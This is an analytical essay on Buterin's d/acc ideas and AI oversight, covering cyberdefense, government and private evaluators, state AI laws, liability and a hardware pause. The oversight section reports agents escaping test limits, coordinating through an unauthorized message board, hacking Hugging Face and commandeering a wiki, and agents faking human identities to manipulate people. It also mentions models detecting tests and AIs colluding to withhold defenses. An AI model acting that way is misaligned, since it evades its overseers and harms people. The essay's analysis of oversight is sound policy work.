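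That replacement may not last. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack that lowered the company's long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind NIST's main choices. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC saw no reason for organizations to change their plans. NIST's decision to approve algorithms based on different mathematics looks wise, and somebody will have to keep testing all of them.

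### Cheap bug-finding and slow patching

In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined security-testing tools with cheap AI models, which made them faster and more persistent, but they exploited only familiar weaknesses. The agency judged that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

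D/acc's reply is that AI can make defense cheap too, and there is good evidence for this. In 2025 the US military's research agency, DARPA, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, so public money again paid for something d/acc wants. Models have improved a great deal since then. The head of the NCSC said that the project behind Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

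A patch protects only the people who install it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health-service trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and the health service's own technology agency had told trusts to install it. (A young security researcher working from his bedroom stopped the attack's spread, so decentralized defense did help on the day.)

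Verizon reported in 2024 that organizations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws on CISA's list of those already under attack. If they patch at a steady rate, the share still exposed after *t* days is

0.5^(*t*/55)

If attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, about 31 percent of organizations will have fixed it in time. If AI cuts that to one day, only about 1 percent will have fixed it. Finding bugs faster can therefore make slow organizations less safe for a while, even as the software improves. David Chismon of the NCSC also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

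Automatic updates solve much of this for phones and browsers, but they require trust in whoever sends them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Automatic updates are the quickest way to patch everyone, but they let one company disable all of its users' machines, which is the type of dependence Buterin dislikes. Open code and independent checks before release would reduce the danger but slow updates somewhat.

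Water plants mostly can't use automatic updates. Their controllers may be decades old and no longer supported by the manufacturer, and an operator has to keep the water flowing during the work. An AI assistant might eventually do for thousands of towns what one volunteer did for Wilder. That would be a major success for d/acc, though Chismon doesn't think autonomous defenses are mature enough to rely on yet. Even with a perfect assistant, a town of 1,500 people would still need money to replace an old controller.

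## Who can oversee AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves whom to tell about the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. The public also learns about most events inside AI companies when a company chooses to disclose them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Moody reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before disclosing it.

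In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Britain's minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*). Supporters of d/acc have reason to prefer many independent overseers to one ministry, while critics think companies will submit only to a state, and which side is right depends on the task.

### What oversight involves

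| Task | A government | A private evaluator | An open community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing inside companies | Can demand documents and access, if a law allows it | Sees what the company agrees to show | Depends on leaks and on what companies publish |
| Measuring models | Can do it well if it can hire experts | Often has the most experienced testers | Can run many tests on released models |
| Setting duties | Can bind every company in its territory | Can write standards that companies may ignore | Can propose standards and criticize companies |
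| Compelling compliance | Fines, orders and lawsuits | Can publish its complaints or leave | Can organize boycotts and bad publicity |
| Coordinating across borders | Treaties and joint testing | Can work in several countries by contract | Shares tools freely but can't commit any country |

Testing a finished model, for example by asking it for help with growing a dangerous virus, can miss a great deal. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use new models internally long before releasing them, and the danger depends partly on how well they monitor that use. Some models can also tell when they are being tested.

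An open community is strongest where anyone can download the model. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Volunteers can therefore study a model fairly close to the most advanced systems. They can't study the leading closed models in the same way, and they can't read a company's incident log at all.

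### Britain, the United States and the European Union

Three public bodies do most of the government work on advanced models in the West, and they have very different combinations of expertise and legal power.

| | AI Security Institute (Britain) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A much smaller team | More than 125 in 2025, for the whole AI Act |
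| Budget | About £66 million a year | About $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | Can demand it |
| Power over companies | None | None | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and orders to withdraw a model |

Britain's institute, AISI, opened in 2023 and hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly by paying far more than the civil service usually does. Buterin has praised Britain for building this kind of expertise. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, so outsiders can use the same tools as the government.

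The American center, CAISI, is part of NIST, the agency that ran the encryption competition. CAISI has shown that a small team can be useful. In 2025 it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. AISI meanwhile sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

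OpenAI had invited those tests. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026. The institute had no legal power to require it. Three months later, the minister Chris Elmore told the MP David Reed in a parliamentary answer that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). That may be true of most of those models, but the testing depends on the companies' goodwill.

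A government tester can also cause problems. Moody reports that during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. AISI published an account of what happened, whereas OpenAI went months without publishing one about the wiki.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of the most capable models, test the models or appoint outside experts to test them, and restrict or recall a model. These powers cover American companies that offer their models in Europe. But the office's staff must also write guidance, support European AI companies and help 27 countries apply the rest of the AI Act. In 2025 the office sought outside contractors for about €9 million of technical safety work. Combining the EU's powers with Britain's testers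 would create a much stronger overseer than either has now.

Countries have so far cooperated mainly by sharing methods. The British and American institutes tested some models together in 2024, and ten governments, counting the EU as one, founded a network of such institutes that year. China wasn't among them. Elmore said that AISI would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami. Standards help countries compare test results but don't commit anyone to act on a bad result.

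### California, New York and Illinois

American states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

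The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. The office has to run a confidential reporting channel, receive regular summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, and publish an anonymized report each year from 2027. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't let these officials enter a company or test its models, so they mostly have to judge whether the company's paperwork is honest. It helps them by protecting employees who report serious dangers.

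New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks. The department also licenses cryptocurrency businesses, several of which left the state in 2015 instead of applying, so people in Buterin's field know it as a demanding regulator. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the department had opened registration for AI developers.

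A fine of that size won't deter much by itself. Suppose reporting an incident would delay a product by a month and cost the company $100 million, and a company that hides an incident has a 50 percent chance of getting caught. The average penalty for hiding it is then $500,000. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, for an average penalty of $750 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to both figures, but state officials would need far larger fines to make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it.

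Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits spare the state from hiring its own model testers, but it will still need staff who can recognize a careless audit. State officials may also have to defend these laws in court, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI rules.

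### METR at Anthropic

Private evaluators now see more of some AI companies than any government does. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do on their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* described a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk teams.

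METR is willing to criticize the reports it reviews. METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

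The access also gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speedup came from using AI to do the research.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators were free to describe the gaps and to share their highest-level conclusions about risk.

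Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, then asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explained that the redacted material could speed up other AI developers, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

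It seems fair to ask developers to let a few MPs read documents in a locked room, because this wouldn't help a rival. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but they struggle to enforce this against people abroad. In a democracy, their access shouldn't depend on whether the person holding the papers visits Britain. It did in 2018, when one committee got internal Facebook emails by sending an official to the London hotel of an American software executive who had them.

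Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. A bank can't remove its examiners, and obstructing them is a crime. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could do little except tell the public. California's law might help a little, because a company that promises outside evaluation in its published plan must follow through. But the company can change the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

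Gyges is right about authority but probably too pessimistic about METR's honesty. METR published its unfavorable review in May, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access in October. Legal power doesn't guarantee good oversight. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them.

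### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible groups without being forced to, but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's promise.

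The table compares three of the autumn's arrangements.

| Arrangement | Team or length | Redactions | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can require them in set categories | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI may request them, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Nothing learned in staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
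| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI may request them | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the terms of the nonprofit's access: it isn't comparable to an employee's, OpenAI approves which of its staff may take part, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Someone with authority will therefore see all of it, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own board.

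The six people on Apollo's team face similar limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential condition, and the team has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models might act against users.

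In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out another gap: none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. That would discourage the worried engineers whom inspectors most want to meet from coming forward. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

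OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed, but much less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise.

### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator can become less willing to deliver bad news to whoever pays it. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to embed a second group of evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Their combined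 investment would average at least $400 million a year, about 40 times CAISI's budget.

Donors can keep some evaluators independent of the companies. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. The critics' premise that voluntary funding is too scarce therefore looks weak here. A few hundred specialists can examine the handful of companies at the frontier, which is a much smaller job than monitoring sewage in every town. However, donations don't give those specialists a right of access to the companies.

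An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the method of payment can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement in a study of 473 factories (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2013). For a random group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

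Smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than an AI model's intentions, and nobody has suggested that METR falsifies anything. But the auditors in Gujarat remained private. The regulator only had to choose them, pay them and check some of their work, and even a fairly small agency could do the same for AI. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

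### Requests from inside the industry

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories had technical skill, inside knowledge and often valuable shares, but still thought they needed government support.

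AI companies face a free-rider problem like the one with the sewage monitor. If one company slows down, everyone is slightly safer, but that company loses ground to its rivals. A company can still choose to stop, but it can't make its competitors do the same. In a question to the British government, Reed mentioned Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies, and to let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

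David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The worry has a solid basis. If the required evaluators and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would take 4 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04 percent from one earning $50 billion. Large companies also find it easier to hire people whom officials know. Onwurah's letter complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior job at Anthropic while he still chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research. (Clifford also co-founded Entrepreneur First, the incubator behind the d/acc program.)

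Sacks's charge of capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. A waiting period would mostly slow whichever company is using its own models to move fastest, and METR's findings suggest that this includes Anthropic. Licenses that only a rich company could afford would be a much clearer case of capture. Congress could also reduce that risk by funding evaluations with a levy proportional to revenue, so that small developers would pay less than large ones.

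### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The same government that would receive these powers recently punished an AI company for asking for limits. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised products out of government systems.

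In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the company requested a rehearing on October 13. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

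The Pentagon had a reasonable point that an elected government should decide, rather than Anthropic. An army also can't have a supplier changing what its tools will do in the middle of a war, as Ukraine's trouble with Starlink shows. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from someone else. With the designation, it also showed every other supplier that they could be punished for disagreeing.

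This supports Buterin's side better than any of the evidence about COVID-19. The government's main oversight agency for AI has no power to compel a company, but its military found a way to hurt one within months. Anthropic wanted limits on the two uses that Buterin fears most, robot soldiers and cheap surveillance. If officials had already been able to block risky training, as Amodei proposes, they would have had another threat to use in the dispute.

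The case also partly supports the critics. Anthropic has won one ruling and can still appeal the other, because courts can overrule the executive branch. No court could restrain an AI company that controlled its own robot army in the same way. But courts are slow, and a company with less money than Anthropic might have given in before the first hearing.

### Two keys

One way to keep a strong overseer in check is to require a second body's agreement before it can act. Suppose a government can order a company to stop a training run, and two bodies judge each order. Each body supports 20 percent of unjustified orders and rejects 20 percent of justified ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, 4 percent of unjustified orders go through, but 36 percent of justified ones fail. If either can approve an order alone, 36 percent of unjustified orders go through and 4 percent of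 justified ones fail.

A time limit improves on both arrangements. An agency could stop a run on its own authority for ten days, after which a court would have to approve any extension. The order would take effect at once, which suits dangers that appear suddenly, and a wrongful order would delay the company by only ten days. Judges would also have a narrower question to decide than whether AI in general is safe, and outside evaluators who had already worked in the company could help them answer it quickly.

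The two bodies have to be really separate, because two departments that answer to the same president may make the same mistake for the same reason. American law has long tried to solve this with commissions whose members a president couldn't easily dismiss, but Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 despite such a rule. Courts, state governments and foreign regulators are harder for one administration to control. New York's office and the EU's would still exist if a president closed CAISI.

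The EU has the most complete set of checks in law. Companies can challenge the AI Office's fines before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel or reduce them, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model it has missed. Nobody has yet seen this system handle a serious dispute with a leading developer.

Congress set up a similar arrangement for accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor had earned large consulting fees from the company and had approved misleading accounts. Private firms still audit American companies, but a separate board now inspects the auditors. A compulsory levy on public companies and brokers funds the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. In the 2010s, people who had worked at the board passed its secret inspection plans to the accounting firm KPMG, which used them to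 prepare the audits due for inspection. A KPMG partner reported the leak inside the firm, KPMG told the regulators, and in 2019 the commission fined the firm $50 million.

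## What role for governments the later statements accept

Buterin has added to the jobs he would give government since 2023. Most of the additions involve setting rules, and he arrived at them mainly by thinking about AI. He writes much less about who should buy vaccines or run clinics.

### 2023: culture before law

The original essay credits a treaty with saving the ozone layer and public money with improving solar panels. Near the end, Buterin tells libertarians that d/acc is a version of their own outlook, but one that, at least if cultural interventions don't work, is "willing to accept government interventions today" to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later.

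Buterin had seen cultural pressure work on Ethereum, which runs on several independent programs so that a bug in one won't bring down the network. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 percent of the network. Developers campaigned for people to switch, and Prysm's share fell below 45 percent. Buterin describes this as social pressure filling the role of an antitrust regulator. But the success was only partial, because a bug that disables more than a third of the network can still stop Ethereum from finalizing transactions. The people who switched also already believed in decentralization and stood to lose their own money if Prysm failed.

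Buterin concedes that many markets tend toward monopoly and thinks superintelligent AI would tend toward it even more strongly. This seems to support a role for government, but he doesn't say how to decide that persuasion has failed.

After reporting his polls, Buterin asks whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing. The ban might exempt biomedical AI, and governments could require developers to open-source whatever remained legal. This is the most forceful role for the state that the essay considers. Enforcing the ban would take inspectors in every country with a large data center, which is more state power than many of d/acc's critics ask for.

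### 2024: a budget and a British example

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin accepted governments as funders, estimating that "at most $5 billion" of government money could pay for many of the missing defenses. He also liked Britain's approach of building expertise before regulating. A government that employs people who can test models is less likely to write rules that soon become outdated.

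Buterin also told 80,000 Hours that it was "fair" to ask what use his long list of defenses would be if powerful AI were five years away. He spread his own guesses about when it would arrive over five, 50 and 500 years. He had lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome from about 10 percent to 8 or 9, partly because AI seemed to have improved less in the previous year than in the year before. He no longer had that impression in November 2026, when he summed up two years of progress as going from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

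### The short-timelines objection

By January 2025, Buterin thought the objection needed a policy in reply. Suppose a defense would take *D* years at the present pace, and extra effort makes the work go *s* times as fast. Dangerous AI is *T* years away, and a pause would add *P* years. The defense is ready in time if

*D*/*s* ≤ *T* + *P*

NIST took eight years to choose its new encryption standards. If d/acc had doubled the speed, it would have taken four years, which is a year too long if dangerous AI is three years away. A one-year pause would provide the extra year. Replacing the old controllers in every water plant might take 20 years, or ten at double speed, and no pause Buterin proposes is long enough for that. Speeding up defenses and slowing down AI therefore work better together than either alone, but some defenses would still be late.

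AI could make the defensive work much faster than that. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems wipe out nearly everyone by about 2030. Buterin replied in 2025 that better defenses could counter the methods the AIs would use. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic answered that the defenses in this scenario would also come from AI. If the best systems were all working together against people, they could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor one.

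People can catch a poor vaccine in a trial and a false proof with a proof checker, but it is much harder to notice that an AI has withheld a good idea. The critic's argument is strongest if the leading systems all cooperate and weaker if several developers have really independent models, which is a reason to value d/acc's opposition to monopoly and to want more time.

### Who pays for an AI accident

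Buterin's preferred regulation is liability, which lets people who are harmed sue for damages. He came to it after criticizing SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to modify. Buterin thought opponents had exaggerated the danger to open-source developers, but he considered the bill too closely tied to the technology of the time. Within months, DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. Liability doesn't need a cost threshold because it depends on the harm caused.

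| Who would pay | Reason to choose them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They decide what the AI does | Some have little money or are anonymous |
| Deployers, who offer a model as a service | They have money and influence over safety | An open model may have no deployer |
| Developers | They design and train the model | They lose control of an open model once others modify it |
| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks | Many more people would secure their computers and laboratories | Many owners couldn't pay for a catastrophe |

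Buterin likes user liability best because it would encourage companies to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that keep taking instructions from a person. Customers who were liable for what an AI did would avoid one that might do something expensive on its own. He also worries that if developers bear all the liability, they will protect themselves by closing their models, checking everyone's identity or refusing service to whole countries.

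He suggests deciding how much developers and deployers should owe by treating liability as a tax on control. A programmer who publishes a model and can no longer change what others do with it would owe little. A company that runs the model on its own servers could stop a dangerous request, so it would have a duty to use some of that control for public safety.

Liability works badly when the harm is much larger than the defendant's assets. Suppose a company with $100 million runs a system that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The average damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so its average loss is $100,000 a year. It would therefore refuse to spend $200,000 a year on a precaution that removed the whole risk.

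Compulsory insurance helps. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of coverage for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress had to create that system and also capped the industry's liability, so the public would probably bear much of the cost of a very large disaster. An AI version would need similar legislation, and insurers would have much less experience to use in setting prices.

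No court can award damages after human extinction. As a partial answer, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts impose punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm in circumstances that could easily have produced a catastrophe. Judges would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, but companies would have a reason to prevent one.

Courts are also slow. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and the US Supreme Court did not rule on the punitive damages until 2008. Liability can still change behavior before a court rules, because insurers and investors look ahead. But it seems too weak to rely on alone if superintelligence is a few years away, and Buterin admits it wouldn't restrain armies.

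### The hardware pause

If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would support something more "muscular", a hardware pause that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical time. Chipmakers would build in the switch ahead of time, but it would do nothing at first, and governments would hope never to use it.

In the most developed version, every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it keep running only if it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not stop one company's machines while leaving another's running. This is a clever answer to Buterin's worry that governments exempt their own militaries, because a general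 who wanted to keep an army's data center running would have to keep every rival's running too.

Buterin would exempt laptops and other consumer devices from the scheme. He expects the nuisance of going online for a weekly signature to discourage anyone from extending it to them.

Over two years, a 90 percent cut in computing would leave as much as 73 ordinary days provide, while a 99 percent cut would leave about a week's worth. Better algorithms would also weaken the pause. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the remaining 10 percent of computing could do roughly what 80 percent could do at the start. Algorithmic progress would probably slow, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but a 90 percent cut might still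 delay AI development much less than it seems to.

Because all three signatures are required, any one body could stop nearly all industrial AI by refusing to sign. If each body failed to publish its signature on time one week in 1,000, the chance of an unintended global shutdown would be about 14 percent a year. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it wouldn't stop a government that controlled one of the bodies from threatening to withhold its signature. The scheme therefore centralizes some power, although the signers could only stop AI, not direct it.

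The pause might also come too late, because chips already in use don't have the component. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing doubles every year and every new chip has the component. After *n* years, the old chips provide 1/2ⁿ of the total. Their share falls to 10 percent after 3.3 years and to 1 percent after 6.6 years. If the new chips had started shipping in January 2027, a 90 percent cut would become possible in the spring of 2030. That is too late for people who expect superintelligence in 2028, and Buterin was trying to answer people with that sort of timeline. Governments could act sooner by registering existing chips or cutting off power to data centers, but they could then make exceptions for themselves.

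Buterin specifies the signatures and random inspections. Most of the other requirements in the table follow from what his two proposals would have to do.

| | Liability | Hardware pause |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judges who can decide which system caused the harm and collect from defendants abroad | Judges who can punish tampering and hear complaints from chip owners |
| Inspectors | Investigators who can trace an attack and preserve the records | Teams with access to chip factories and data centers at short notice |
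| Treaties | Agreements to enforce foreign judgments | An agreement among the main chip-making and AI-developing countries, with rules for the three signers |
| Manufacturers | Equipment that records who used it and how | Chipmakers that install the component and make no secret chips without it |

The pause would need the cooperation of only a few manufacturers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. A treaty could begin with a few governments, but China would have to join because it is building its own chip industry. Buterin thinks a treaty should limit everyone equally. He contrasts this with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits.

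He calls both of his answers "temporary stopgaps". He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. The extra time the stopgaps provide is for building the defenses.

### Would a pause need an army?

Coinlive reported an objection to the proposal and Buterin's reply. A critic called it naive to expect countries to give up 90 to 99 percent of their computing without military enforcement, which the critic was sure wouldn't happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought his version was easier than other kinds of pause, because countries would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. To cheat after that, a country would need months of preparation to manufacture new hardware, rather than just secretly flipping a few switches.

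Arms-control negotiators use a similar idea called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to extend Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. This gave other countries more time to react, though it did not make a bomb impossible. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

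Buterin is probably right that a pause wouldn't need soldiers outside every data center, but the critic is right that somebody must be able to punish a country that cheats, with sanctions at least and perhaps with force. Cheating might also take weeks rather than months. Game console owners have repeatedly defeated manufacturers' locks, and a government could assign a whole laboratory to the job. The component would have to withstand that kind of attack on chips the attacker already has.

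A moratorium on new data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would be easier to enforce because such large building sites are hard to hide. It would slow the growth of AI computing, but existing chips would keep running, so it wouldn't provide a way to reduce computing in an emergency. A moratorium in one country would also move some of the construction abroad.

### A game and not a player

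In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Buterin proposed a more general rule, that a government should be a game and not a player. Under this rule, it should provide courts, property rights and fair rules for competition, but avoid competing itself or picking the winners.

The rule resembles what Buterin earlier called credible neutrality, the property of a mechanism that visibly doesn't favor particular people or outcomes. In a 2020 essay he said the designer of such a mechanism should keep specific people and outcomes out of its rules, let everyone check that it follows them, keep it simple and not change it too often. NIST's encryption competition did fairly well by these standards.

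*Balance of power* also gives governments an ambitious job as rule-makers, which is to mandate the spread of technology. Buterin worries that large companies can sell a product worldwide while keeping the knowledge behind it to themselves. He suggests that governments set standards that make products work together, as the European Union did when it required phones to use the same charging port. They could also use taxes to favor companies that share their technology, and limit non-compete contracts so that employees can take their skills to a rival.

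California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers carried knowledge from one company to the next. Even a rule that frees workers from restrictions depends on the government's ability to defend it in court. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the ban and the agency dropped its appeal the following year.

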